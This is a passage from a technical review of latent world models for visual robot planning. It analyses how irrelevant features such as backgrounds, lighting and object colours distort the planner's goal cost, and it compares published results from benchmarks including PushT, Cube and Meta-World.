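The trainable projection brings back the risk of collapse, which the reconstruction term is there to prevent. When Fu and colleagues removed that term on a cube-lifting task, the latent collapsed and planning failed. But reconstruction also favours high variance. With the reconstruction term alone, the best linear projection keeps the leading principal components, whatever they describe, and these could easily include lighting or background. Fu and colleagues expect the unaligned part of the latent to contain some background, and the goal cost includes that part too.

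Fu and colleagues tested planning on nine tasks. With CEM, TC-WM roughly matched the strongest existing models. Its clearest gains came on three tasks in which a robot arm lifts a cube, moves a can or fits a square nut onto a peg, and it beat DINO-WM on all three. These tasks used a different planner, in which a diffusion model generates a sequence of future latents and an inverse dynamics model turns them into actions. The results are therefore good evidence that the smaller latent is useful for control, but they do little to show that it improves a search based on distance to the goal.

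Several ablations support the design. Planning worked poorly with a random projection of the DINOv2 features, so making the latent smaller is not enough. Removing the proprioceptive losses lowered planning success, though the predicted images stayed about as good. The linear projection did better than more complex networks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 worked better than Cosmos, an encoder built to compress images.

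The robot's state is only partly separated from the rest of the latent. On the cube task, the 64 aligned coordinates explained 59% of the variance in the robot's measurements, up from 53% without alignment, while the other 192 coordinates explained 68%. The aligned part holds more of this information per coordinate.

Proprioception also describes the robot, not the object. Fu and colleagues prove that the aligned part can recover the task's physical factors up to a linear map and a constant shift, but the proof assumes that the robot's measurements fully determine those factors. This assumption fails for a cube that the gripper has not touched, so the cube's position has to enter the latent through the reconstruction or prediction losses, much as the block's does in models trained with inverse dynamics.

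### Freezing or adapting the encoder

Zhou and colleagues argue that the encoder should be frozen because perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, whereas robot datasets are small and cover few situations. Their Wall dataset has only 1,920 trajectories. The patch features also helped when the pushed object had a shape absent from training, with DINO-WM succeeding in 34% of attempts, compared with at most 18% for the alternatives.

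It is less clear how much robot data a frozen encoder saves. Terver and colleagues trained their models on between 2% and 100% of each dataset, and planning generally improved with more data, so the dynamics model still needs plenty of examples. All their models used frozen encoders, so the experiment doesn't show how an encoder trained from scratch would have done with the same data. LeWM, which has a much smaller latent, does about as well as DINO-WM on the full PushT dataset.

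A frozen encoder also can't add details it missed. Terver and colleagues found that proprioception consistently improved planning, because DINOv2's patches give only a coarse position. Without proprioception, the simulated arm often came close to the target and then oscillated around it. On SLIM, planning with frozen DINOv2 features compressed by a small trainable layer went badly until Strohm and colleagues added inverse dynamics.

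Adapting the features can bring out such details and remove background, but only if the training signal distinguishes the two. TC-WM uses proprioception for this, and the bisimulation encoder described later groups states by their behaviour. Training an adapter only to predict its own next output would favour keeping the wood grain and losing the block, as it does with LeWM's encoder.

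## How irrelevant features mislead the planner's cost

Wood grain encoded in a latent harms planning only if it changes which candidate plan has the lowest cost, because the planner chooses a plan by comparing the candidates' costs.

### A nuisance term that every plan shares

Rotating a latent leaves all distances unchanged. Suppose that, after some rotation, one group of coordinates $s$ depends only on the control-relevant state and the remaining coordinates $n$ depend only on nuisance features. The goal cost of plan $i$ is then the sum of two squared distances:

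$$C_i = \underbrace{\lVert \hat s_i - s_g \rVert_2^2}_{S_i} + \underbrace{\lVert \hat n_i - n_g \rVert_2^2}_{N_i}, \qquad C_B - C_A = (S_B - S_A) + (N_B - N_A).$$

Suppose plan A ends 0.2 from the goal in the state coordinates and plan B ends 0.5 from it. The state terms are 0.04 and 0.25, so A's cost is lower by 0.21. If the goal photograph shows a different table, the nuisance term might be 7 for both plans. The costs become 7.04 and 7.25, and the difference is still 0.21. CEM uses only the order of the costs, so it keeps the same candidates and arrives at the same plan.

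This argument does not fully cover PLDM's original planner, which adds up unsquared distances over the steps of the rollout. Suppose one plan has state distances of 0 and 1 at two steps, and another has 0.6 at both. Without a nuisance term, the sums are 1 and 1.2, so the planner prefers the first plan. If a nuisance term of 9 is added to the squared distance at each step before taking the square root, the sums are about 6.16 and 6.12, so the planner prefers the second.

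A shared nuisance term also makes the cost look flat. In the first example, B's cost is 6.25 times A's without the term, but only 3% higher than A's with it. A cost that barely varies relative to its mean, as on SLIM, is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the ranking is wrong.

### A state part too faint to outweigh the errors

Now suppose the encoder represents the state at a tenth of its former scale. The two plans end 0.02 and 0.05 from the goal, their state terms are 0.0004 and 0.0025, and the gap between them is 0.0021. The predictor never reproduces the grain perfectly, and its error differs slightly from plan to plan. If that error adds 0.01 more to A's cost than to B's, the planner picks B. At full scale the same error would have been harmless. For a scale factor $\alpha$, the ranking reverses when

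$$N_A - N_B > 0.21\,\alpha^2,$$

so an error difference of 0.01 is enough once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.22.

In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) call feature suppression "static collapse" and describe the latent as a large background part plus a much smaller part for everything that changes. To test its effect on planning, they gave each episode of the Cube task its own photograph as a distant backdrop and left the arm, cube and physics unchanged. LeWM's success rate fell from 74% to 52%. Doing nothing succeeds about 43% of the time on Cube, so the backdrops removed most of LeWM's gain over doing nothing.

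Their remedy is a contrastive loss that, like Gulati and Nemenman's, takes its negatives from the same episode. It compares changes in the latent, such as the predicted $\hat z_{t+1} - z_t$, instead of the latents themselves. Frames whose motion resembles the true next step, as measured by optical flow, count as partly correct. With this loss, success rose to 78% on the altered Cube task and from 14% to 54% on LIBERO-Object, a more cluttered manipulation benchmark. The loss compares only the directions of the changes, so it does not directly require a larger state part. It encourages one only where prediction errors would otherwise blur the direction, and the same condition misleads the planner.

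In the Pong test by Karmann and colleagues, LeWM failed to encode the ball. This is the limiting case, in which the scale factor is effectively zero and the errors alone determine the ranking.

The state part can also be too coarse in scenes without added distractors. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) studied a cube-stacking task that requires the robot's hand to finish within 2 cm of its goal position. A linear probe on LeWM's latent located the hand with a median error of 3.2 cm. Training the latent to encode the hand's position more precisely cut the error to 0.14 cm. Supervising the hand alone did not improve planning, but supervising both the hand and the object raised success from 30% to 35%. Coarse encoding explains some of the failures on this task, but probably not most of them.

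### A background that the predictor has never seen

A new background can reverse the ranking of two plans even if the state part is strong. The predictor network mixes all its inputs in a way it learned on familiar tables. On an unfamiliar table, its error in the nuisance coordinates may depend on the actions it receives. If this error adds 0.30 to the cost of plan A and 0.05 to the cost of plan B, the difference of 0.25 exceeds A's advantage of 0.21. The predicted state can also be wrong, which affects the state term of the cost.

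The errors matter more if the goal photograph shows a different background from the current scene. Let $b$ be the fixed offset between the two backgrounds in the latent and $e_i$ the prediction error for plan $i$. Then

$$N_i = \lVert b + e_i \rVert_2^2 = \lVert b \rVert_2^2 + 2\, b \cdot e_i + \lVert e_i \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the same for every plan, so it does not affect their ranking, but the middle term multiplies each error by the size of the offset. When the backgrounds match, an error of 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to the cost. With an offset of length 5 and an error in the same direction, the middle term adds 0.3, enough to reverse the ranking. A mismatched background is harmless only if the predictor carries it forward with almost the same error for every plan.

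### A background that shifts the apparent state

The encoding may not separate into $s$ and $n$. If it is entangled, the coordinates that describe the block's position also respond to the table's colour. Suppose both plans end to the right of the goal, A by 0.2 and B by 0.5. A darker table shifts the block's encoded position 0.4 to the left in the current scene and in the predictions made from it, but the goal photograph still shows the old table. Plan A then appears to end 0.2 to the left of the goal and B only 0.1 to the right. Their costs are 0.04 and 0.01, so the planner chooses B even though both predictions describe the motion correctly.

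If the goal photograph also shows the darker table, an equal shift in both images cancels in the cost. But the predictor still starts from the wrong position for the block, and might predict a collision with a wall that is far from it. If the shift depends on where the block is, it doesn't cancel.

Appearance shift can harm planning through the predictor's errors, entanglement, or both. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) suspect that entanglement is why DINO-WM plans badly on new backgrounds. They show that the first principal component of DINOv2's features in PointMaze varies mainly with the background and layout. This is weak evidence of entanglement, because features can encode the background strongly without changing how they encode the state, and a maze's layout is relevant to planning.

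A more direct test would be to carry out the candidate plans on the new background, encode the resulting images, and rank the plans by those latents. If this corrected the ranking, the predictor would be the cause. If the ranking stayed wrong, the cause would be the encoding or the distance itself.

### Something else in the goal image has moved

If a distractor is in a different place in the goal image than in the current one, and no action can move it, it adds the same amount to every plan's cost. Like a mismatched background, it then does no harm except to magnify prediction errors.

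An irrelevant object does more harm if the robot can move it, because the planner can then lower the cost by moving it. Suppose the goal photograph shows a stray cup somewhere other than where it is now. Plan A brings the block to within 0.2 of its goal and leaves the cup 0.6 from its place in the photograph. Plan B leaves the block 0.5 away but nudges the cup to within 0.3. The cost, which is the sum of the squared distances, is 0.40 for Plan A and 0.34 for Plan B, so the planner chooses Plan B even though it leaves the block farther from its goal. The encoder and predictor are both accurate here. The planner chooses the worse plan because the goal image includes a position for the cup, which the task doesn't require.

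The robot's own arm causes the same problem. Its pose determines what the robot can do next, so it is not a nuisance feature, but its final value often doesn't matter. *Visual Foresight* (2018) addressed this by replacing the distance with a classifier for whether objects are in the right arrangement. The training images showed the arm in random positions so that the classifier's output would not depend on it. Oberweger and colleagues measured the effect on Cube, where success depends only on the cube. They replaced the goal observation with a target pose for the cube, and a small network predicted a goal latent from that pose. Success fell by up to 10 points when the network did not also receive the current scene as input, because it then had no information about which arm pose would be suitable.

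Planning also succeeds less often when the goal image comes from a different episode. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports that a planner with a five-step lookahead succeeded in 30% of attempts when the goal image came from the same episode, and in 25% when it came from another reset of the task. With a thirty-step lookahead, the figures were 52% and 32%. But a reset can also move the object that the robot has to manipulate, so some of these goal images may have shown the wrong target.

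### Does a lower cost mean a better plan?

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, call a latent "decision-metric aligned" if its cost ranks candidate plans in the same order as their real outcomes. For a given start and goal, they draw 64 random action sequences, score each with the world model, and run each in the simulator. The Spearman correlation between the two resulting rankings is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They average this correlation over 30 pairs of start and goal to get a diagnostic called Plan-Real Spearman.

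Their theory gives a condition under which the ranking must be correct. Let $c$ be a plan's real distance to the goal. Assume that the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and that the predicted final latent is at most $\epsilon$ from the true one. Plan A is then certain to rank above plan B if

$$\mu\, c_B > L\, c_A + 2\epsilon.$$

For the plans that end 0.2 and 0.5 from the goal, an encoder that preserves distances exactly can tolerate prediction errors of up to 0.15. If the encoder shrinks distances to a tenth, the limit falls to 0.015. The theorem does not cover a goal photographed on another table, because two images of the same state would have different latents, and no finite $L$ allows that.

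On PushT, Wang and colleagues compared LeWM, LeWM with an added inverse-dynamics loss, and their own DA-LeWM, which also learns to predict the action from the current latent and a later latent used as the goal. They trained each model for one epoch.

| Model | Variance in the state explained by a linear probe | Rank agreement, random plans | Rank agreement, CEM's final candidates | Planning success |
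|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 90% | 0.280 | 0.036 | 49.3% |
| LeWM with inverse dynamics | 89% | 0.420 | −0.089 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 90% | 0.412 | −0.011 | 92.7% |

The probe scores are almost identical while success differs by 43 points, so whether a latent contains the state is a poor guide to whether its distances are useful. Rank agreement explains part of the difference, since it separates LeWM from the other two models but not those two from each other. It may miss that second difference partly because the measure of real distance adds positions in simulator units to the block's angle in radians without weighting them. An error in the angle barely changes the measured distance, yet success requires the angle to be correct to within 20 degrees.

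The large gap in success also occurs early in training. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWM. Each result comes from a single training run.

For every model, agreement fell to about zero among the candidates in CEM's last round. By then the search has discarded the bad plans, and the remaining ones end at similar distances from the goal. Two plans that end 0.20 and 0.21 away differ in cost by 0.0041, so a nuisance error of 0.01 can reverse their ranking even if the state part has its full strength. Nuisance errors should therefore do the most damage late in the search.

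In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran a version of the test suggested above, but only on familiar backgrounds. They ran the final candidates of a short CEM search in the simulator and ranked them twice, first by their predicted latents and then by the latents of the images the simulator produced. Their measure, normalised regret, is 0 if the top-ranked candidate is always the best one and 1 if the ranking is no better than a random pick. These are the results for the model that Terver and colleagues released.

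| Task | Ranked by predicted latents | Ranked by latents of the real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reaching around a wall (MetaWorld) | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On PointMaze, nearly all of the regret came from prediction errors, but on PushT a perfect predictor would hardly have helped, because distances between the true latents rank the plans almost as badly as distances between the predicted ones. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of mistake, in which a plan predicted to end closer to the goal turns out worse than an available alternative.

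Planning can succeed even when the cost ranks candidates poorly. After a 30-round search in PointMaze, the top-ranked final candidate succeeded in 76% of episodes and a randomly chosen one in 77%. By then the search had moved the whole group of candidates to a good region, and replanning raised success to 91%. A high success rate therefore does not show that the cost ranks the final candidates better than chance.

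### Walls and distant goals

The distance between latents can mislead the planner even when the scene contains nothing irrelevant. The shortest line to the goal may pass through a wall, and a good plan may have to move away from the goal first.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, studied this with a frozen I-JEPA encoder, trained to predict hidden parts of still images. They placed a ball at every permitted position in two simple mazes, encoded each image, and mapped each encoding's distance to a goal latent. No predictor was involved, and the background never changed. This distance, used as the cost, was often low when the ball was directly across a wall from the goal, where it looks close but must travel far to reach the goal. DINOv2's features had the same problem.

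They then trained a small adapter that transforms the predicted latent and the goal latent just before the planner compares them. They kept the encoder and predictor fixed. The training data came from the planner's own attempts, which started close to the goal and then progressively farther away. They trained the adapter so that later images on a successful route had a lower cost than earlier ones, without using the true path lengths.

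| Test cases | Original cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall (two rooms and a doorway), all | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| DotWall, goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 (82%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| PointMaze, route with a detour | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

Most of the gain came from routes around a wall, so the adapter mainly made the cost account for obstacles. It could also have learned to ignore irrelevant parts of the I-JEPA features, which might explain the four extra successes within one room, but the experiment does not test this. When the wall and doorway were moved, the adapted cost still ordered pairs of positions correctly 86% of the time, versus 72% for the original cost. The method needs a signal that an attempt has succeeded and enough starting points to cover the space,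 which would be much harder for a robot arm than for a ball in a plane.

LeWM's own latents have a similar fault on TwoRoom. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that the distance between two latents stops growing once the agent's positions are about 80 units apart, and shrinks beyond about 120. A planner far from the goal can therefore lower its cost by moving further away. Yet a linear probe on the latents explained 99% of the variance in position. Singh suggests that many latent coordinates are unrelated to the distance between positions and dilute the coordinates that do reflect it. The unrelated coordinates need not be nuisance features, since little besides the agent's position varies in this scene. They may be complicated functions of that position.

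Singh then changed only the cost. For goals 100 steps away, success rose from 26% to 88% when the planner used the distance between positions decoded by the probe, and to 98% with a cost trained to estimate how many steps separate two frames. At equal distances, this learned cost was 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall, whereas the original latent distance was 4% lower. However, the learned cost depends on an accurate predictor. With the official LeWM weights, success was only 34% using the learned cost, compared with 70% using the decoded positions and 14% using the original cost.

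Distance to the goal becomes less useful for ranking actions as the goal moves further away. Alrasheed and colleagues tested predictors on five frozen encoders, using simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. At various points in an expert demonstration, they used the model to predict where the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives would lead, and scored each by how close it came to a later frame of the demonstration. They counted the ranking as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the alternatives scored better than the expert. The ranking was reliable for frames up to five to ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range.

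The predictions themselves stay useful for much longer. On four tasks with doors and drawers, where the target was twenty steps away, 33% of the random alternatives had a lower cost than the expert's plan when the model predicted five steps, and none did when it predicted all twenty. A short rollout can rank plans wrongly because a good plan and a bad one can both end it far from the target, and the good one may have begun with a detour.

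The test that most clearly excluded irrelevant features replaced the whole learned model with the simulator. The planner then had perfect predictions and scored plans by the true positions of the hand and the objects, so neither backgrounds nor prediction errors could affect the cost. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead while the rollout stayed at five steps. With the learned model, intermediate goals five steps apart raised success from 30% to 76%, but they came from an expert's solution of the same episode.

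Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, identify another problem, one of timing. A planner may score the state at the end of a long rollout but carry out only the first part before replanning, so it chooses actions based on a state it never reaches. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom. This was not enough in a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where planning with the best latent cost reached 26.5%, compared with 79% to 93% for planning through waypoints.

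All these faults also occur on plain backgrounds, so a low success rate in a cluttered scene is not enough to blame the clutter. Chen and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by comparing plain and altered versions of Cube with the same task, physics and training settings. Walls, distant goals and badly timed scores would affect both versions, so the 22-point loss must come from the backdrops.

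## Planning success when the scene's appearance changes after training

Chen and colleagues included the photographic backdrops of their Cube test in the training data, whereas tests of appearance shift change a colour, a light or an object only after training. Factors other than colour account for most of the gap in one published table, where DINO-WM's success rate on PushT is 94% in the unaltered scene and 10% with a new background colour.

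### Which goals the colour tests used

In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, the first report on their software platform, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found that DINO-WM succeeded in 94% of attempts when the start and goal came from expert demonstrations like those in the training data, and in 12% when they came from recordings of a random policy. The table of results for altered scenes includes only the 94% figure for comparison.

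In the second report on the platform, Maes and colleagues label the same table as using random-policy recordings. All thirteen of DINO-WM's success rates for altered scenes match those in the first report, but the rate for the unaltered scene is now 20%. DINO-WM's success rate is therefore either 2 or 10 points lower with the new background colour, depending on which baseline is right. Each rate appears to rest on 50 attempts, so the difference is either one or five attempts, which is too few to establish an effect. The result also doesn't show that DINO-WM tolerates new backgrounds, because its success rate was already too low to fall much.

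LeWM and PLDM did better on the random-policy goals, so their results are more informative. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "painted T" is the green landmark on the canvas.

| Change to PushT | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Colour of the canvas | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Colour of the agent | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the painted T | 14 | 10 | 20 |
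| Position of the painted T | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Angle of the agent | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Shape of the agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

LeWM and PLDM did much worse with every new colour, and worst with a new canvas colour. However, the results for changing the agent's angle cast some doubt on the size of these losses. The agent is a disc, so turning it should hardly change the image, yet success fell to 14% for LeWM and 22% for PLDM. The altered and unaltered tests may have differed in some other way that lowered success for several of the changes.

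A separate test of LeWM avoids this problem by comparing many canvas colours with one another. Success stayed high near white and along the green axis of the colour wheel, and collapsed towards strong reds, blues and purples. Poor visibility might explain the failure on blue, since a blue canvas could hide the blue agent, but it can't explain the failure on red because nothing in the scene is red. Maes and colleagues suggest that green is safer because the painted T made it familiar during training. They conclude that LeWM depends on particular contrasts between background and foreground.

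They also placed solid squares at random positions in the image. All the models they tested tolerated a few squares, but success then fell quickly, roughly quadratically with the number of squares. The squares stay in place throughout an episode, as a slow nuisance feature would. However, they can also hide the block or the agent, in which case no encoder can recover its position from the image.

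Prediction error was a poor indicator of whether a plan would fail. It grew across four increasingly unfamiliar settings, with 256 trajectories in each, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This fits the earlier analysis of the goal cost, in which an error matters only if it changes the ranking of the plans.

### Recolouring the objects instead of the background

Measurements in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) suggest that the damage from recolouring an object in PushT doesn't depend on how many pixels change. LeWM and PLDM did at least as badly with a recoloured agent as with a recoloured block, although recolouring the agent changes only 0.28% of the pixels and recolouring the block changes about 2.9%.

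The information colour gives the encoder may matter more. The block and the painted T have the same shape, so colour is the easiest way to tell which one can move. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) reached this explanation in *AdaJEPA* while testing a method for adapting a model during planning. They trained a JEPA from scratch on ordinary PushT images, then planned with the block, the painted T or the agent coloured red. In other tests, they blurred or darkened the images or added salt-and-pepper noise.

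After each block of actions, the robot gets a new image showing their result. AdaJEPA then takes one gradient step on the ordinary prediction loss over recent transitions, updating only the last layers of the encoder and predictor. It replans with the updated model and restores the original weights before the next episode.

Adaptation clearly raised success under blur, noise and darkness, but helped only modestly when the block or the painted T turned red. A possible explanation is that the encoder cannot tell the objects apart when the block is red. A small update to the last layers can recalibrate predictions but may not restore that lost distinction. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the encoder confused the objects, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Adaptation also improved planning on unaltered PushT, so some of the gain under blur or darkness may have come from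 a generally better model.

Changes in shape and size need separate treatment because they affect how an object moves as well as how it looks. A square block turns differently from a T when the agent pushes it, so a planning failure may mean that the predictor learned the wrong contact dynamics for the new object.

### Giving each object its own vector

An object-centric model encodes an image as a small set of vectors, called slots, each meant to describe one object. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this encoding makes planning more robust. Its model, SlotContrast-WM, starts from frozen DINOv3 features. An attention module makes the slots compete for regions of the image, and a contrastive loss keeps each slot on the same object from frame to frame. On PushT, the four slots separate the agent, the block, the painted T and the background.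 On Cube, three slots separate the arm with its shadow, the cube and the background.

The predictor then predicts the next set of slots, and the goal cost averages the squared distances over them:

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_k - z_{k,g} \rVert_2^2.$$

A new background could in principle affect only the background slot. It would still contribute to the cost, which averages over every slot, and it could also change how the attention module divides the image.

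Nazirjonov and colleagues trained SlotContrast-WM, DINO-WM and LeWM on a single rendering of each task and then changed one factor at a time. On PushT, they tried three new colours each for the agent, the block, the painted T and the canvas. When objects were recoloured, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success, DINO-WM's success fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new canvas colour was difficult for all three models and worst for LeWM. Every model failed when an object's shape changed.

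On Cube, by contrast, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM stayed close to their original success rates under every change, including a brown or magenta floor, brighter or dimmer light, and a camera turned by 5 degrees. LeWM's success rate held up fairly well when the cube or arm was recoloured or the cube was resized. But new floor colours and camera angles lowered it to nearly 48%, the success rate of random actions, so its model was contributing almost nothing.

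The high success rate of random actions on Cube also limits how far any model's success rate can fall there. SlotContrast-WM succeeded in about 73% of attempts on the unaltered Cube task, compared with 85% on PushT, where random actions succeed 2% of the time. If it did no better than random actions, its success rate would drop by about 25 points on Cube and 83 on PushT. DINO-WM's stability on Cube is evidence of robustness, but losing the same number of points would mean a much larger loss of planning ability on Cube than on PushT.

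Both robust models use frozen pretrained features, so Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute the robustness more to the features than to the slots. This is plausible, but LeWM also differs from both models because it compresses the whole image into one vector, so a change anywhere in the image can affect every coordinate. Testing a pretrained encoder with a single output vector under the same shifts would help separate the two explanations.

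Slots did matter for ordinary planning. Across training checkpoints on PushT, success rose with a measure of how cleanly the slots separated the objects (correlation 0.96), then levelled off. The study didn't test whether cleaner slots also make planning more robust to new colours.

### Dim light with a bright goal image

Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, traced the effects of an appearance shift through the encoder, predictor and planner. They darkened the camera images to a fifth of their brightness but left the goal image unchanged. A robot would face the same mismatch if it worked at dusk from a goal photograph taken at noon.

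Lee and Zhang tested each model in dim light on only the Cube tasks it had solved in normal light. DINO-WM still solved 8 of 17, and LeWM solved 2 of 15. Some of these losses may be ordinary variation between planning runs, but that can't explain LeWM's result, because LeWM still solved 11 of 15 when Lee and Zhang blurred the images instead.

Lee and Zhang tested the predictor by giving it the same actions from a normal image and a darkened one, then comparing the two predictions five model steps later. The difference shrank to 23% of its original size with DINO-WM and to 85% with LeWM. To see whether this changed the ranking of plans, they scored the same 300 candidate plans from both images. The plan that ranked first in normal light had a median rank of 2 in dim light with DINO-WM and 93 with LeWM.

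LeWM's failure thus involved a badly disrupted ranking of candidates. DINO-WM's ranking changed far less, although the model lost more than half its tasks. But the check covers only the first round of candidates, and small errors can do more damage later in the search.

On drawer tasks, DINO-WM's success fell from 60% to 52% in dim light and to 50% with overexposed images. With 50 tasks, neither drop is distinguishable from chance. The predictor reduced the initial difference further here, to 5% in dim light and 8% with overexposure.

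### Noise, snow and missing patches

None of these comparisons includes a video encoder. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested four frozen video encoders of similar size. V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1 predict the features of hidden patches, while VideoMAEv2 reconstructs their pixels. VideoPrism combines masked prediction with a contrastive loss that matches videos to text.

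Each encoder had the same kind of predictor, with 3.2 million parameters, and the same CEM planner. The tasks were opening a drawer and closing a door in the Meta-World simulator. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes out of 60.

| Encoder | Clean | Impulse noise | Snow | Missing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98 | 42 | 47 | 50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 97 | 18 | 27 | 22 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
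| VideoPrism | 32 | 3 | 0 | 17 |

The V-JEPA encoders were clearly better on average, but success differed greatly between the tasks. With V-JEPA 2.1 in snow, the planner closed the door in 28 of 30 episodes but never opened the drawer. Gripping a handle requires much more precision than pushing a door. Precision may also help explain the gap between encoders on clean images, where a linear probe located the object to within about 1 cm using V-JEPA features and 2 cm using features from the others.

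Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the trained predictor with one with random weights. In snow, success on the door task fell from 28 of 30 to none, so the result depended on the learned dynamics. On clean images, V-JEPA 2 closed the door almost as often with the random predictor (27 of 30) as with the trained one (28 of 30). The planner follows intermediate images from an expert's solution, so greedily matching the next image can be enough to close the door.

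These degradations only partly resemble a slow nuisance feature. Impulse noise, which corrupts isolated pixels, and snow usually change from frame to frame, and missing patches can hide the handle or the gripper. A new tablecloth, by contrast, stays fixed and leaves every object visible. The closest match in the study is a change of brightness, but Alrasheed and colleagues tested it only on action recognition, where V-JEPA 2.1 was again robust. The dim light in Lee and Zhang's tests and the recoloured PushT scenes are better models of such a feature.

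Alrasheed and colleagues argue that feature prediction doesn't reward an encoder for preserving surface details such as noise. The moving-dot experiments are consistent with this for noise that changes in every frame. The argument is less convincing for a fixed texture, which an encoder can preserve without increasing its prediction error. Alrasheed and colleagues' study also doesn't include a DINO encoder, so it doesn't show whether V-JEPA would plan better than DINO-WM in a recoloured scene.

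When an encoder is built to ignore appearance, its latent can be stable because it ignores the disturbance or because it responds weakly to everything, including the action. In one of their recognition tests, removing half the patches from a video barely changed VideoPrism's features, which kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals. Yet a classifier trained on those features recognised the action only 2.7% of the time, compared with 46.1% for V-JEPA 2.1, whose features changed more.

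### Why the same model does well in one test and badly in another

DINO-WM barely works in the colour tests by Maes and colleagues but still performs well in those by Nazirjonov and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the source of the goals. Maes and colleagues took theirs from random-policy recordings, which put the agent and block in arrangements that are rare in expert demonstrations, and DINO-WM mostly failed on these goals even before any colour changed. The planner does not explain the difference, because both groups used the same CEM settings and carried out each plan in full before replanning.

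Planner settings matter when comparing either study with AdaJEPA, which replans after every five actions and allows 20 plans per episode. Frequent replanning gives the robot more chances to correct a bad push, but it doesn't remove the shift, because every new plan starts from an image with the same unfamiliar colour. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the unadapted model often stopped improving after the first few plans, while the adapted one kept improving.

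The variety of the training images may explain much of the difference between encoders. On PushT, LeWM's encoder is trained only on images with a white canvas. This training doesn't require it to represent the canvas colour, but it also doesn't teach it to respond to a red canvas as it does to a white one. DINOv2 was trained on millions of photographs with varied backgrounds. Cube's shaded three-dimensional scenes look more like those photographs than PushT's flat drawings do, which may be why DINO-WM is steadier on Cube. DINO-WM's predictor is still trained on one rendering, though, and Toso and colleagues found that new backgrounds hurt DINO-WM on PointMaze too, which led them to try varying the backgrounds during training.

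LeWM's planning success collapsed when the objects in PushT changed colour, but not when those in Cube did. Cube's arm and cube are easy to tell apart by shape, whereas PushT's block and painted T are not. Cube's lenient scoring probably also helps.

Planning success can also depend on whether the goal image shares the new appearance. DINO-WM lost few points on Cube when Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the simulated light, but it lost more than half its solved tasks when Lee and Zhang darkened the camera images but not the goal image. The second change was also more severe, so the two studies don't show how much of the loss came from the mismatch. For the PushT colour tests, it is unclear from the descriptions whether the goal image had the new colour, which makes it harder to tell whether the encoder, the predictor or the cost was at fault.

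### Tests on real robots

The most direct evidence from real robots comes from policies rather than planners that search for a way to reach a goal image. *Mask World Model* (2026) trained each policy on four tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task under one set of conditions, and tested it with a changed tablecloth, lighting or object colour. The paper's own method succeeded in 56.3% of attempts under new lighting, 42.5% with recoloured objects and 27.5% on new tablecloths. GE-ACT, a competing policy, succeeded in 3.8% on new tablecloths. As on PushT, changing the background reduced success more than changing the objects.

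*Dynamic Forcing* (2026) describes such failures. It compares policies built on models that predict both future images and actions, with 25 trials per task on a table covered by a black cloth. In one fruit-picking trial, a policy placed the red fruit correctly but then stalled before the green one. Another policy misaligned its gripper and never picked up the red fruit. Similar mistakes occurred on the original desk, where two policies moved a broom without touching the bottle cap they had to sweep up. A single failed trial on the black cloth therefore doesn't show that the cloth caused the failure.

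*V-JEPA 2* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence for planning from goal images. Its action-conditioned model controlled Franka robot arms in two laboratories without further training for either one. Success averaged about 76% in the first laboratory and 63% in the second across seven test conditions. The model can plan in unfamiliar surroundings, at least when its training recordings cover many scenes. But the laboratories differed in more than their backgrounds, so the 13-point gap does not isolate the effect of appearance.

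*RoboJEPA* (2026) also plans on a real Franka arm, using a single goal image, and success generally rose as the models grew from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The team recorded each goal image on the robot itself after placing the object by hand, so its background and lighting should have matched the current scene, whereas those in a photograph from another day would not. *CF-JEPA* was designed to resist visual distractors but has so far been tested against them only in simulation. It also assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, which would be false if a person worked beside the robot.

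## Grouping states by how they behave instead of how they look

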